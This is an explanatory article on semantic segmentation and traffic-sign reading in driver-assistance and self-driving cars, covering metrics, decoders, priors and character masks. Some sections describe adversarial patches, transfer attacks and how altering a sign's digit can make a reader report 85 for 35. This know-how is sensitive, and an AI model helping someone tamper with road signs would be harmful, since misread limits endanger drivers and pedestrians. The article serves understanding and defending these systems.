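# Semantic Segmentation and Sign Reading in Self-Driving Cars, and How They Fail When the Scene Is Physically Altered

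## How a car's cameras label the road and read its signs

Self-driving cars, and many cars that only assist the driver, get much of their information about the road from cameras behind the windshield. Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel in the camera images a class, such as road, car, person or traffic sign. Traffic sign recognition (TSR) finds the road signs in the images and determines what they mean. Both rely mostly on neural networks trained on hand-labeled images, and these networks can err when the scene differs from those images, for example when snow covers a sign or a sticker alters a digit.

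Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is common in cars on the market. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence that 13 of them use a windshield camera for TSR. The European Union requires new cars to have intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which determines the speed limit, often with a camera that reads signs, and warns the driver.

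### From light to picture

A car's lens, sensor and image-processing software all affect the picture of a speed-limit sign before any neural network receives it. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes a camera setup typical of the car industry at the time. The cameras had two-megapixel sensors and took 17 frames a second, with a rolling shutter that exposed the rows of each frame one after another. The sensors stored brightness in 16 bits, enough to capture deep shade and bright sky in the same frame. Software then reconstructed full color from pixels that each recorded only one color (debayering), corrected the geometry, and compressed the 16 bits into 8 along a logarithmic curve.

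These steps can distort the image of a sign that nobody has altered. The light-emitting diodes of an electronic sign switch on and off too fast for the eye to see. A short exposure may fall in an off phase, and a rolling shutter captures different rows of the image at different phases. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues, 2026) explains that the display can then appear with missing segments, cut-off words and characters that come and go between frames.

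An object's width in pixels is roughly its real width times the camera's focal length in pixels, divided by its distance from the camera. With a focal length of 2,200 pixels, a plausible value for a forward camera with an image 2,048 pixels wide, a sign 0.6 meters wide is about 53 pixels across at 25 meters, 26 at 50 meters and 13 at 100 meters. All later steps have only those pixels to work with.

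### Giving every pixel a class

A segmentation network has two parts. The encoder turns the image into a coarser grid of features: where the picture held three color values per pixel, each cell of the grid holds hundreds of numbers that summarize a region and its surroundings. The decoder brings this summary back toward full resolution and produces, for each pixel, one score z per class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

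p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(k)), where the sum runs over all classes k.

The network labels each pixel with its most probable class. A pixel on the rim of a sign might get probabilities of 0.7 for traffic sign, 0.2 for building and 0.1 for all other classes combined, so the label map would show "traffic sign" there. Because the probabilities cover only the listed classes, any other kind of object still gets one of those labels. Checking for low probabilities does not reliably catch these cases. In the survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) note that image classifiers often give high-confidence answers for inputs unlike their training data.

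Training sets the internal weights of the network by means of a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the human labels. The usual choice is pixel-wise cross-entropy:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(i, y(i))

Here N is the number of labeled pixels, y(i) is the class that the annotator gave to pixel i, and p(i, y(i)) is the probability that the network assigned to that class. A pixel adds 0.11 to the sum if the network gave the right class a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave a probability of 0.1. The training program changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers L. Every pixel counts equally in this formula, so a class with few pixels has little influence on the weights unless developers make its pixels count more.

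The standard class list comes from Cityscapes, a dataset that Cordts and colleagues recorded in 50 cities, most of them German. Annotators outlined 5,000 of the images in detail, spending more than an hour and a half on each. The benchmark scores 19 classes: road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic light, traffic sign, vegetation, terrain, sky, person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle. *CAR* (2021), a project that added attributes to objects in Cityscapes, counted 20,868 annotated traffic signs in the detailed images and criticized driving datasets for giving them no attributes. Because a stop sign and an 80 km/h sign get the same label, a network trained on these labels can show where a sign is but not what it requires.

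### How the score treats a small sign

Researchers grade segmentation by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For a single class,

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the pixels that correctly received the class, FP those that received it wrongly, and FN those that belong to the class but received another label. The mIoU is the average over all classes. Take a toy image of 1,000 pixels, with 600 of road, 380 of building and 20 of sign. The network labels 20 road pixels and 10 sign pixels as building and gets everything else right.

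| Class | TP | FP | FN | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 580 | 0 | 20 | 580/600 = 0.967 |
| Building | 380 | 30 | 0 | 380/410 = 0.927 |
| Sign | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10/20 = 0.500 |

The mIoU is 0.798, although 97% of the pixels are labeled correctly. Because mIoU is an average over classes, missing half of the sign in this image lowers the score considerably.

On a real test set, most of that protection disappears because researchers add up the pixels of all images before they divide. The class statistics in *Adding Seemingly Uninformative Labels Helps in Low Data Regimes* (2020) show traffic signs in 94.4% of Cityscapes images but on only about half a percent of the pixels. In *InfraParis* (2023), another driving dataset, signs take up 0.18% of the pixels and road 9.75%. If signs also cover half a percent of the 500 Cityscapes validation images, at 2,048 by 1,024 pixels each, that makes roughly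 five million sign pixels. The 60-centimeter sign at 50 meters covers about 550 of them. That sign may set the speed limit for the whole road, but a network that misses it completely loses only about 0.01 percentage points of IoU on the sign class, and about 0.0005 points of mIoU when averaged over 19 classes. Papers usually print the score to one decimal place.

Because IoU favors large objects, Cordts and colleagues proposed a second score that gives more weight to the pixels of small objects. They tested both scores by halving the resolution of the correct labels and scaling them back up. Ordinary IoU hardly changed, while the weighted score clearly fell. The weighted score covers only people and vehicles, the classes in which annotators outlined each individual separately, so signs are measured only by ordinary IoU.

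### The networks of 2025 and 2026

Convolutional networks, the older family, compute each feature from a small neighborhood of pixels, and many of them run fast. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues, 2025) uses PIDNet, ICNet and BiSeNet as its real-time models and SegFormer as its example of a transformer. A vision transformer cuts the image into square pieces and relates every piece to every other, so distant parts of the scene can influence a label. The pieces are often 16 pixels wide, which is wider than the sign appears at 100 meters.

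Mask2Former, another widely used design, labels whole regions instead of classifying each pixel on its own. As Kerssies, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model*, the network holds a set of learned queries, and each query produces one mask (a region of the image) and one class for it. During training, an algorithm pairs each annotated segment with one query and corrects both the mask and the class. Their own network, EoMT, feeds the queries directly into the last blocks of the transformer and has no separate decoder. *A3-FPN* (2026) still builds on the established designs, adding a feature-combining module to SegFormer and Mask2Former and reaching 80.8% and 81.1% mIoU on Cityscapes.

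Many developers now start from an encoder already trained on a huge image collection. *DINOv3* (2025) offers a family of such encoders, including versions as small as 21 million parameters that were trained to match the outputs of a 6.7-billion-parameter model. *AD-SAM* (2025) adapts Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, to road scenes.

Computing time limits what a car can run. In the table below, the figures for BiSeNet and LMIINet, which combines convolutions with a transformer, come from *Real-Time Semantic Segmentation on FPGA for Autonomous Vehicles Using LMIINet* (2025). The figures for the two networks on the Jetson come from *Real-Time Semantic Segmentation with Optimized RetinaNet Architectures for Embedded Automotive Systems* (2026), and the rest come from Kerssies and colleagues.

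| Network | Cityscapes mIoU | Frames per second | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiSeNet | 68.4% | 105 | Titan XP (desktop) |
| LMIINet | 72.0% | 100 | RTX 2080 Ti (desktop) |
| Lightweight RetinaNet variant | 74.1% | 28.9 | Jetson Xavier NX (embedded) |
| Same design, ResNet-50 encoder | 76.8% | 9.4 | Jetson Xavier NX (embedded) |
| EoMT, large | 84.2% | 25 | H100 (data center) |
| Mask2Former with ViT-Adapter, large | 84.5% | 7 | H100 (data center) |

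The speeds are not comparable across processors, but the networks with the best scores need a data-center processor to reach even 7 or 25 frames a second. *An Efficient Semantic Segmentation Decoder for In-Car or Distributed Applications* (2025) reports the same difficulty. Its baseline for in-car use ran at 1.1 to 1.4 frames a second on Cityscapes, and a redesigned decoder raised that to between 4.5 and 16.5. The networks that lead benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to what a given car runs.

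### Finding the sign and reading it

To read signs, a system usually relies on a detector, a network that draws a box around each sign and attaches a confidence score. Wang and colleagues distinguish fast one-stage detectors such as YOLO from two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which are known for accuracy. At 50 meters, the box around the example sign would measure about 26 by 26 pixels. The system then processes the contents of the box differently depending on whether it treats the sign as a picture or as text.

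A classifier treats the detected sign as a picture and picks one answer from a fixed list of sign types. In some systems the detector does this itself. The best-known list comes from the German benchmark GTSRB, which has 43 classes and about 52,000 images. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares 22 datasets with between 8 and 313 classes, and merges public collections into one with 454. The classifier treats "50" as one sign type on the list, not as a number, and nothing in the list itself places it closer to "60" than to a deer warning. Because the classifier can use color, shape and layout together, it may still get the answer right when the digits are hard to read. But it can't correctly identify a sign outside the list. If the list has 30, 50 and 80 but not 40, the classifier labels a 40 sign as one of the other types, unless the developer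 has added a way to reject doubtful inputs.

A text recognizer outputs characters. *Visual attention models for scene text recognition* (Ghosh, Valveny and Bagdanov, 2017) describes an early example. A convolutional encoder produces a set of feature vectors, each tied to a place in the cropped image. An attention module assigns each place a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and passes the weighted sum to a second network. This network also receives its own previous output, and it gives a probability for each character in its alphabet. For "50", the weight would fall first on the left half, producing "5", then on the right half, producing "0", after which the network would output a stop symbol. A search procedure keeps several candidate strings and selects the one with the highest sum of log probabilities. An expectation about what this kind of sign contains, called a category prior,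 can also influence the reading through the link from one character to the next. According to Ghosh and colleagues, software for scanned documents is no substitute because it is tuned for black text on white paper under even light.

The method for reading a sign depends on how much its content varies. Stop signs, yield signs and standard speed limits have a fixed design within a country, so a classifier is enough. Street names, direction signs, message boards and the small plates that restrict a limit to certain hours have too many possible combinations to list, so their text has to be read with optical character recognition (OCR). Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues use both methods in a prototype for road works. A trained detector and classifier handle printed speed signs and digital ones that show only a number. For message boards, the detector crops the board from the image, OCR reads the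 text, and the software looks for "Speed Limit" or "MPH" together with digits.

Vision-language models, which take images and text together, make the distinction between the two methods less clear. CLIP, which did well on unfamiliar regions and rare signs in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, can match a picture against a list of written descriptions. A developer can extend the list by writing a new description, but the answer still comes from the list.

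Manufacturers rarely disclose how their production cars label the road and read signs, so the methods are mostly unknown. Commercial systems are closed-source, as Wang and colleagues point out, and there is no effective general way to reverse-engineer them. An outsider who sees a car misread a speed sign usually cannot tell whether a classifier chose the wrong sign type or a recognizer got a digit wrong.

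### From a reading to a speed limit

A single frame is weak evidence, so systems track a sign over several. The road-works prototype accepts a speed sign only after tracking it for at least 15 frames, with the same limit in at least 80% of them. At 15 frames a second, this takes about one second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 meters. On 35 minutes of the researchers' own driving, the system reached 95.45% precision and 53.85% recall, which corresponds to 21 limits read correctly and 18 missed. It raised one false alarm and never reported a wrong speed. The strict checks may partly explain both the absence of wrong speeds and the many missed signs. Commercial systems commonly go further and keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, a design that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization.

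The system can then compare the speed limit read by the camera with the one stored in a digital map. The map helps when a truck hides the sign or when there is no sign. It is least useful for temporary limits, which Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues observe are rarely added to maps. If the camera and map disagree, the system needs a rule for choosing between them, and in a closed-source product that rule is hidden along with the rest of the software.

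Once the system has read a speed limit, it may show the limit on the dashboard, trigger a warning, or set the car's speed. The prototype produces an audible cue for drivers and a speed value for automated control. The same misreading can therefore put the wrong icon on one car's dashboard and change another car's speed.

Some newer systems are end-to-end, meaning a single network takes the camera images and outputs a path or driving commands. Engineers train it largely on recorded driving, and it need not produce a label map or a speed limit along the way, which makes a reading error harder to trace. Other systems include a vision-language model that answers questions about the scene in text, so it may read and interpret a sign in one step. Language can also replace the class list in segmentation. *Image Segmentation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual design, in which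 a vision encoder processes the image, a language encoder processes a written request, and a mask decoder marks the matching pixels. Segmenting from text is more flexible but has been less accurate. A text-aligned version of DINOv3 scored 36.9% mIoU on Cityscapes in open-vocabulary segmentation, compared with 84% for networks trained for that dataset.

### Altered scenes and attacks

A physical perturbation is a change to the world, rather than to the image file, that alters what the camera records. Some perturbations are natural, such as rain, fog, low sun and faded paint. Others are accidental, as when someone puts a band's sticker on a stop sign or lets a hedge grow over it without thinking of car cameras. Deliberate perturbations are meant to make the system err. A sticker produces the same image whether it is accidental or deliberate, but the distinction matters for judging risk because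 an attacker may search for the network's weakest point.

Even mild changes in weather can affect a network's score. When Cordts and colleagues tested a network on different parts of Cityscapes, it scored 4.5 percentage points higher on images taken in cold weather and 0.9 points lower on images from warm days. They attributed the difference to the softer light of cloudy skies. They had deliberately left out heavy rain and snow, so a network trained only on their images has no training for either when it is used on the road. Houben and colleagues discuss such mismatches as domain shift, in which the images in use follow a different distribution from the training images and performance usually drops.

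An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually by optimization, to make a network err. The attacker changes the input to raise the loss, without changing the weights that were trained to lower it. The classic version adds faint noise to every pixel of one image file. Shekhar and colleagues explain that this is of little use on a road because the noise fails when the camera sees the scene from another angle or in different light. An adversarial patch confines the change to a visible printed pattern. Its makers optimize it over scaled, cropped and mirrored versions of many images so that it still works when the view changes. In segmentation, a patch can also change the labels of pixels it does not cover.

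In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model's weights and uses them to compute the pattern. In a black-box transfer attack, the attacker computes the pattern on another model and then tries it on the target. Wang and colleagues treat transfer as the realistic case for commercial cars because outsiders cannot inspect the software. White-box results are closer to a worst case, and a high success rate is weak evidence that the pattern would work on a commercial car until someone has tested it on one.

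Researchers also classify attacks on signs by their effect. A hiding attack keeps the system from detecting a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it report a sign that is not there. An attacker may also leave the sign detectable but change how it is read, so that the system locates a speed limit sign correctly but reports the wrong number.

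## How expectations about a sign enter the reading

A worn or altered digit can leave several readings open, and a sign reader chooses among them partly by what signs of that kind usually carry. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine this expectation with the image:

p(reading | image, sign type) ∝ p(image | reading) × p(reading | sign type)

The posterior, on the left, is the probability of a reading once the camera has recorded the sign. The likelihood, p(image | reading), is the probability of getting this image if the sign carries that reading. The category prior, p(reading | sign type), is the share of signs of this type that carry it. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives probabilities that add up to one. This form of the rule assumes that the sign type affects the image only through the reading, which is a fair approximation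 for the shape of a digit.

### When the prior outweighs the image

Suppose the image favors reading a over reading b. Writing the rule once for each reading and dividing removes the common sum and leaves odds:

p(a | image, type) / p(b | image, type) = [p(image | a) / p(image | b)] × [p(a | type) / p(b | type)]

The posterior odds are therefore the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. The system reports b when this product is less than one, which rearranges to

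p(b | type) / p(a | type) > p(image | a) / p(image | b)

So the reading is b when the prior odds for b exceed the image's likelihood ratio for a. If the image favors a by 20 to 1, the reading is a when the prior odds for b are 10 to 1, but b when they are 100 to 1. A close view of a clean sign gives a very large ratio, so the prior hardly matters. Distance, dirt and damage push the ratio toward one, until the reading depends almost entirely on the prior.

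If a sign reader gives a sign a prior probability of zero, no image can raise that probability. Engineers often set such a prior without calling it one, for example by giving a classifier a fixed list of signs, which rules out any sign not on the list. The table shows where expectations usually enter a sign reader.

| Where the prior sits | Effect on an unexpected reading | Can a clear image still win? |
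|---|---|---|
| Closed label set | Probability zero for any sign off the list | No |
| Lexicon (list of permitted strings) | Probability zero for any other string | No |
| Character mask, such as "digits only" | Probability zero for any other character | No |
| Language model learned inside a text recognizer | Lower probability for strings that were rare in training | Yes |
| Map or road-type data | Lower probability for limits unusual on that road | Yes, unless a rule always prefers the map |

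A network doesn't deliver the likelihood and the prior separately. Speech recognition researchers have worked on this problem for years. *Internal Language Model Estimation Through Explicit Context Vector Learning* (2022) explains that a network trained to turn recordings into text learns the posterior directly, and that this posterior already contains a prior from the training text. An engineer who multiplies it by another prior counts part of the expectation twice. *Internal Language Model Estimation based Adaptive Language Model Fusion for Domain Adaptation* (2022) likewise notes that Bayes' rule calls for a likelihood where the network supplies a posterior.

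The remedy is to estimate the built-in prior and subtract its logarithm from the score. *Internal Language Model Training for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021) describes a way to estimate the prior by replacing the audio part of the decoder's input with zeros and recording the output probabilities. The equivalent for a sign reader would be to blank out the image features, so that any string that still got a high probability would get it only from the training data.

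### Reading with CTC

*FlexReader* (2026) divides current text recognizers into two groups by how they decode features into characters. One group uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), and the other uses an encoder and a decoder, usually with attention.

*An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network for Image-based Sequence Recognition* (Shi, Bai and Yao, 2015) gives the standard account of CTC for images. The network scales the cropped text to a height of 32 pixels and turns it into a row of feature vectors, each covering a vertical strip called a frame. An image 100 pixels wide yields about 25 frames. Recurrent layers pass information along the row in both directions. For each frame, the network then outputs a probability for every character and for one extra symbol, the blank.

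Choosing one symbol per frame gives a path. The decoder merges repeated symbols in the path and then deletes the blanks, so "--33-5--" becomes "35", with the dash standing for the blank. To produce "55", a path needs a blank between the two fives, because otherwise they merge into one. Many paths lead to the same string, and the probability of the string is the sum over all of them:

p(string | image) = Σ p(path), where p(path) is the product of its symbol probabilities over the frames.

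Finding the most probable string exactly takes too long, so the simplest decoder picks the most probable symbol in each frame and collapses the result. This can produce the wrong string. For example, if two frames each have a probability of 0.6 for the blank and 0.4 for "5", the most probable path is two blanks, at 0.36, and the decoder outputs nothing. But the three paths that collapse to "5" have probabilities of 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16, which add up to 0.64, so "5" is the more probable string.

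A CTC decoder doesn't feed its chosen characters back into the network, so it has no built-in language model. The recurrent layers can still learn which characters tend to appear next to each other, and engineers can add a prior during decoding. *Scene Text Recognition with Sliding Convolutional Character Models* (2017) lists three options: decoding with no prior, with a lexicon, or with a language model, which it describes as a weaker constraint than a lexicon.

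Shi and colleagues' lexicon method starts with an unrestricted reading. The software then collects all lexicon entries within three edits of that reading, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character, and picks the entry with the highest CTC probability. If the method were applied to a two-digit speed sign, every two-digit limit on the list would be within three edits of the reading. The software would therefore always output a limit, even if the network had given all of them very low probabilities.

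### Reading with attention

For each character t, the attention recognizer of Ghosh and colleagues forms a new weighted sum of the image features:

z(t) = Σ β(t, i) x(i)

Here x(i) stands for the features at place i, and the weight β(t, i) depends on them and on the decoder's internal state after the previous character. The decoder then combines z(t) with that state and the previous character, which mixes information from the image with the learned expectation. If nearly all training strings that began with 3 continued with 0 or 5, the decoder will tend to read a blurred second digit after a 3 as one of those two. An error in the first digit also affects how the decoder reads the second, because it takes into account what usually follows the wrong digit.

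Ghosh and colleagues added a separate language model to the search for the best string:

score = Σ [log P(c(t) | c(t−1), image) + α log Θ(c(t) | c(1) … c(t−1))]

Here Θ is the probability of a character given the ones before it, estimated by counting strings in a 90,000-word dictionary. α sets the weight of this language model. When the researchers also used a lexicon, they gave any string outside it a score of minus infinity, the logarithm of a zero prior.

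The best results came with α between 0.25 and 0.3. Because α multiplies a logarithm, it acts as an exponent on the odds, so an α of 0.25 reduces a preference of 100 to 1 to about 3.2 to 1. Such a low weight may have worked best partly because of double counting. The researchers' data fit that explanation, since the language model raised accuracy by around 8 percentage points with half a million training images but by around 4 with far more. They suggest that, with the larger training set, the recognizer had learned a stronger language model of its own.

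A prior in a decoder's weights is harder to inspect or change than a lexicon, which developers can edit directly. In *Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?* (Zhang, 2026), a recognizer read the misspelled sign "VEICHLES" as "VEHICLES", and several tests of the network's inner layers pointed to the decoder as the source of the error. Zhang excluded all-digit strings, so the analysis does not measure how strongly such a prior affects the reading of speed limits.

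### Lists, masks and formats

With a closed label set, the prior applies to the sign as a whole. For instance, Zhao and colleagues include the number in the class name "Maximum Speed Limit 15".

A character mask does the same for single characters. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, set out the arithmetic for language models, and it carries over to a sign reader unchanged. The decoder sets the probability of every forbidden character to zero and divides the others by their sum:

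q(c) = p(c) / Z, where Z is the total probability of the permitted characters.

Reddy and colleagues call Z the feasible mass. They use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, to measure how far the mask has distorted the original probabilities. Here the divergence equals log(1/Z), which is close to zero if the network gave nearly all its probability to permitted characters.

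Speed-sign readers have long been designed to recognize only digits. *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (Moutarde, Bargeton and colleagues, 2009) describes a system that cut possible digits out of a detected sign and classified each with a small network. The network had ten outputs, one per digit, so it had none for a B. The researchers trained it on 2,762 images of digits and 2,789 cut-outs of other things so that it could also reject shapes that weren't digits. On about 150 minutes of French daytime video, the system read 250 of 281 speed signs correctly, missed 29 and misread 2. Most of the misses occurred when noise or an obstruction kept the software from separating the digits. The paper reports no test on altered signs.

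The same question arises in license plate reading when a character breaks the expected format, and systems handle it differently. *PatrolVision* (2025) converts characters by shape, so a B in the numeric part of a Singapore plate becomes an 8. *An Efficient and Layout-Independent Automatic License Plate Recognition System* (2019) also swaps B for 8, but only on Brazilian and Chinese plates, where the layout fixes which positions hold letters and which hold digits. It doesn't do this for American, European and Taiwanese plates because letters and digits may appear in any position. Its conversion table also turns Z into 7, so a 2 misread as a Z comes out as a 7.

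*Towards End-to-end Car License Plate Location and Recognition in Unconstrained Scenarios* (2020) ranks whole strings instead and accepts the first that fits the plate format. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, a 2026 paper on surveillance cameras, the system stores a reading only if it matches the Romanian plate format and has a confidence above 0.4, and it does not repair readings that fail.

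### An altered 3

Suppose someone has altered the 3 on a 35 mph sign. All numbers in this example are illustrative. For the first character, the recognizer assigns probabilities of 0.55 to B, 0.25 to 8 and 0.20 to 3. For the second, it assigns a probability of 1 to 5.

| Reading | Recognizer alone | With the digits-only mask | With mask and road-type prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| B5 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
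| 85 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| 35 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.99 |

The mask removes B and leaves a total probability of Z = 0.45. Dividing by Z gives 0.25 / 0.45 = 0.56 for the 8 and 0.20 / 0.45 = 0.44 for the 3, so the system reports 85. Tape on a 35 mph sign caused the same misreading in a test of production cars, although outsiders can't tell whether a mask was involved. Converting B to 8 by shape would also give 85, as would taking the best string that fits the format. Only a system that rejects badly formed readings would report nothing.

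The mask adds no evidence about whether the character is a 3 or an 8, since the 8 leads by 1.25 to 1 both before and after. It does help in one respect, by raising the probability of the true digit from 0.20 to 0.44. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove for language models that a mask never lowers the probability of the correct answer unless it excludes that answer.

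Their proof concerns how often the answer is right, so by that measure an unusable answer is as bad as a wrong one, but the two have different consequences in a car. "B5" is not a speed, so the software that receives it can discard it and wait for a better view. "85" is 50 mph too high, but it is a plausible limit, so the software can't detect the error from its form.

The 0.55 probability that the mask discards also signals that the character is abnormal. Suppose the recognizer gives digits a total probability Z of 0.99 for an ordinary 3. For the altered 3, Z is only 0.45, and the distortion log(1/Z) rises from 0.01 to 0.80. If the software stored Z before applying the mask, it could flag the reading or withhold it until the car is closer.

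A low Z alone doesn't identify the cause, because dirt, blur, a badly placed crop or a real letter on the sign could also lower it. Reddy and colleagues found that in language models, a low Z often reflects formatting requirements, such as an opening bracket, when the model may well have the right answer. Developers would therefore have to set the alarm threshold using Z values from many ordinary signs.

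Z can also stay high when the reading is wrong. An alteration that makes the 3 look just like an 8 leaves nearly all the probability on digits. A softmax over ten digit classes always gives Z = 1 because it has no other characters to assign probability to. In an attention recognizer, the learned prior may have shifted the probabilities before any mask applies. In Zhang's tests, one recognizer's wrong answers had a mean confidence of 0.93 on rare strings and 0.89 on more ordinary ones.

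The type of road can supply a prior. If the car is on a city street where a limit of 35 is 100 times as common as 85, and the image favors 85 by 1.25 to 1, the posterior odds for 35 are 100 / 1.25, or 80 to 1. The system reports the correct limit, as it would with any prior for 35 above 1.25 to 1. However, it now assigns 35 a probability of 99%, and the result no longer shows that the sign's first character looked most like a B.

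The error can return if the software combines frames as though each were independent evidence. It would then multiply their likelihood ratios, and 21 frames with a ratio of 1.25 each give a combined ratio of about 108. At 15 frames a second, the wrong reading would overtake the prior after 1.4 seconds. But the frames aren't independent, because the same alteration appears in all of them, so 21 frames may contain little more evidence about the true digit than one.

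### A new limit and an old map

The same arithmetic can suppress a correct reading. Suppose a road authority has just lowered a limit from 50 to 30. In numbers that are again illustrative, the image favors 30 by 20 to 1, and the map, which still lists 50, favors 50 by 100 to 1. The posterior odds are 100 / 20, or 5 to 1, for 50, so the system reports 50 with a probability of 0.83, even though nobody has tampered with the sign and the camera has recorded it well.

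Maps are least reliable where a sign gives new information. They lack temporary limits and, as Bargeton, Moutarde and colleagues point out in *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography* (2010), the variable limits shown on electronic signs. A prior of 100 to 1 against the new limit may be right on average over all roads but far too strong at a construction site. If the software lowered the prior to 10 to 1 when it detected traffic cones, the odds would favor the new limit by 2 to 1.

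Another option is to give the prior less weight everywhere. With the exponent of 0.25 from Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, the map's odds of 100 to 1 shrink to 3.2 to 1, and the new limit of 30 is favored by about 6 to 1. The road-type prior also shrinks, but 35 is still favored over 85 by about 2.5 to 1. Both signs are then read correctly, but only with these numbers. An alteration that favored 85 by more than 3.2 to 1 would outweigh the weakened prior, and Ghosh and colleagues tuned the exponent on words, not speed limits.

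Multiplying also assumes that the camera and the map make errors independently. Bargeton and colleagues observed both sources fail together on a highway exit with a limit of 50. The map software placed the car on the main road, and the camera picked up the main road's 80 sign, so both gave 80. Any rule that simply weighs the two sources will report 80 with even more confidence. The researchers turned to explicit rules that also accounted for lane changes.

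### Whether real signs fit the prior

Speed signs often have words as well as digits. The usual American sign has "SPEED LIMIT" above the number. Moutarde and colleagues also list signs that say "REDUCED SPEED" and small ones with only "M.P.H." below the number, neither of which their system could yet read. Their digit-based system needed another network to check the area above the digits, so that it would not mistake a truck limit for a general one.

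In Europe, the word "ZONE" on a 30 sign extends the limit to a whole area, so it still applies when the car turns into another street within it. Small plates below a sign can restrict it to a lane, a class of vehicle or certain weather. Bargeton and colleagues' system handled about 90% of the main speed signs correctly but detected only 80% of the plates for exit lanes.

A sign-reading system can get every digit right and still give the driver the wrong limit. *Retrieval-Based Interleaved Visual Chain-of-Thought in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (2025) includes a photograph of a 70 sign above a 50 sign that applies only to goods vehicles. The numbers on a sign may also have nothing to do with speed. A Chinese sign in *SignReasoner* (2026) bans trucks from 6:00 to 22:00 on Zhongshan Road and gives a weight of 1.5 tonnes. A digits-only mask applied to the wrong part of this sign would produce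 numbers that are not speed limits.

Expectations about the number itself can also be wrong. The French recordings of Moutarde and colleagues contained signs for 45, though a developer might assume that European limits are multiples of ten. A system that enforced this assumption as a hard rule would misread even a clear 45 as another limit or miss it entirely.

All this suggests applying the mask only to the part of the sign that holds the number and reading the rest without it. The system must also have the sign type right, because the prior depends on it. When the type is uncertain, the correct calculation averages over the possible types:

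p(reading | image) = Σ p(reading | image, type) × p(type | image)

A system that picks the most probable sign type before it reads the characters leaves out the terms of this sum for all other types. If it mistakes a truck limit for a general one, reading the digits more accurately won't correct the mistake.

### What priors gain

Despite these failures, developers have good reason to use priors. On the IIIT5K benchmark of 3,000 cropped words, Shi and colleagues got 78.2% right without a lexicon, 94.4% with a list of 1,000 words for each image and 97.6% with a list of 50. These results overstate the benefit of a lexicon because the benchmark's lists always include the correct word. A general spell-checking dictionary of 50,000 words is a fairer test, and it still raised accuracy on another benchmark from 89.4% to 95.5%.

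The gain can be even larger when the image is poor. In *Intergration Of Visual Inter-word Constraints And Linguistic Knowledge In Degraded Text Recognition*, Hong used five articles totaling 11,402 words. The recognizer's first choice was right for 57.1% of the words. Choosing among its ten best candidates by grammar and by which words commonly occur together raised accuracy to 83.2%, a net gain of almost 3,000 words.

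Ghosh and colleagues saw a smaller gain on photographs of street scenes, where their language model raised accuracy from 68.2% to 75.6%. Blurred or damaged characters are common on the road, and a recognizer with no expectations about words would misread many more of them. These expectations cause errors mainly on unusual text. In *On Vocabulary Reliance in Scene Text Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call a recognizer's memorized vocabulary a "double-edged sword" because it can cause misreadings of words missing from the training data, even when the image is clear.

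These results are for words, and a prior helps less with speed limits. Replacing one letter of an English word rarely gives another word, so a dictionary can often correct a single error. Replacing the first digit of 30 can give 10, 20, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90, all of which were limits in Moutarde and colleagues' French recordings. A list of legal limits can rule out "38" or "B0", but to tell 30 from 80 the system needs a clearer image or a prior about the particular road. That prior can also be wrong, as with the outdated map that suppressed the new limit of 30.

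## Laboratory tests of text readers

Researchers test how expectations influence a text reader by comparing its accuracy on ordinary material with its accuracy on material that violates those expectations, such as a word absent from its training data or a familiar logo with an extra stripe. The comparison is fair only if the unusual images are as easy to see as the ordinary ones, and the studies differ in how well they ensure this.

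### Words outside the training vocabulary

In 2020, Wan and colleagues measured vocabulary reliance, the degree to which text recognizers depend on the words in their training data. They trained four recognizers with the same type of encoder on the same synthetic images, then tested them on the IIIT5K dataset. Accuracy was 15.3 to 22.5 percentage points lower on words that were not in the training data.

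Some of that gap could come from the images rather than the words. To separate the two causes, the researchers collected 3,172 distinct words from five other benchmarks and generated two training sets of about seven million images each. One set contained only the collected words. The other contained random strings with the same mix of lengths, from which a recognizer can't learn any words. They then split IIIT5K into 1,354 images of collected words and 1,646 images of other words.

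| Decoder | Collected words | Other words | Gap in points | Gap after training on random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 93.7% | 61.0% | 32.7 | 9.8 |
| CTC | 91.6% | 73.6% | 18.0 | 10.3 |
| Segmentation | 92.3% | 78.8% | 13.5 | 10.9 |

Even the recognizers trained on random strings did about 10 points worse on the second group, so those images must be harder for reasons other than vocabulary. Subtracting this difference leaves a gap of 22.9 points for the attention decoder, 7.7 for CTC and 2.6 for segmentation.

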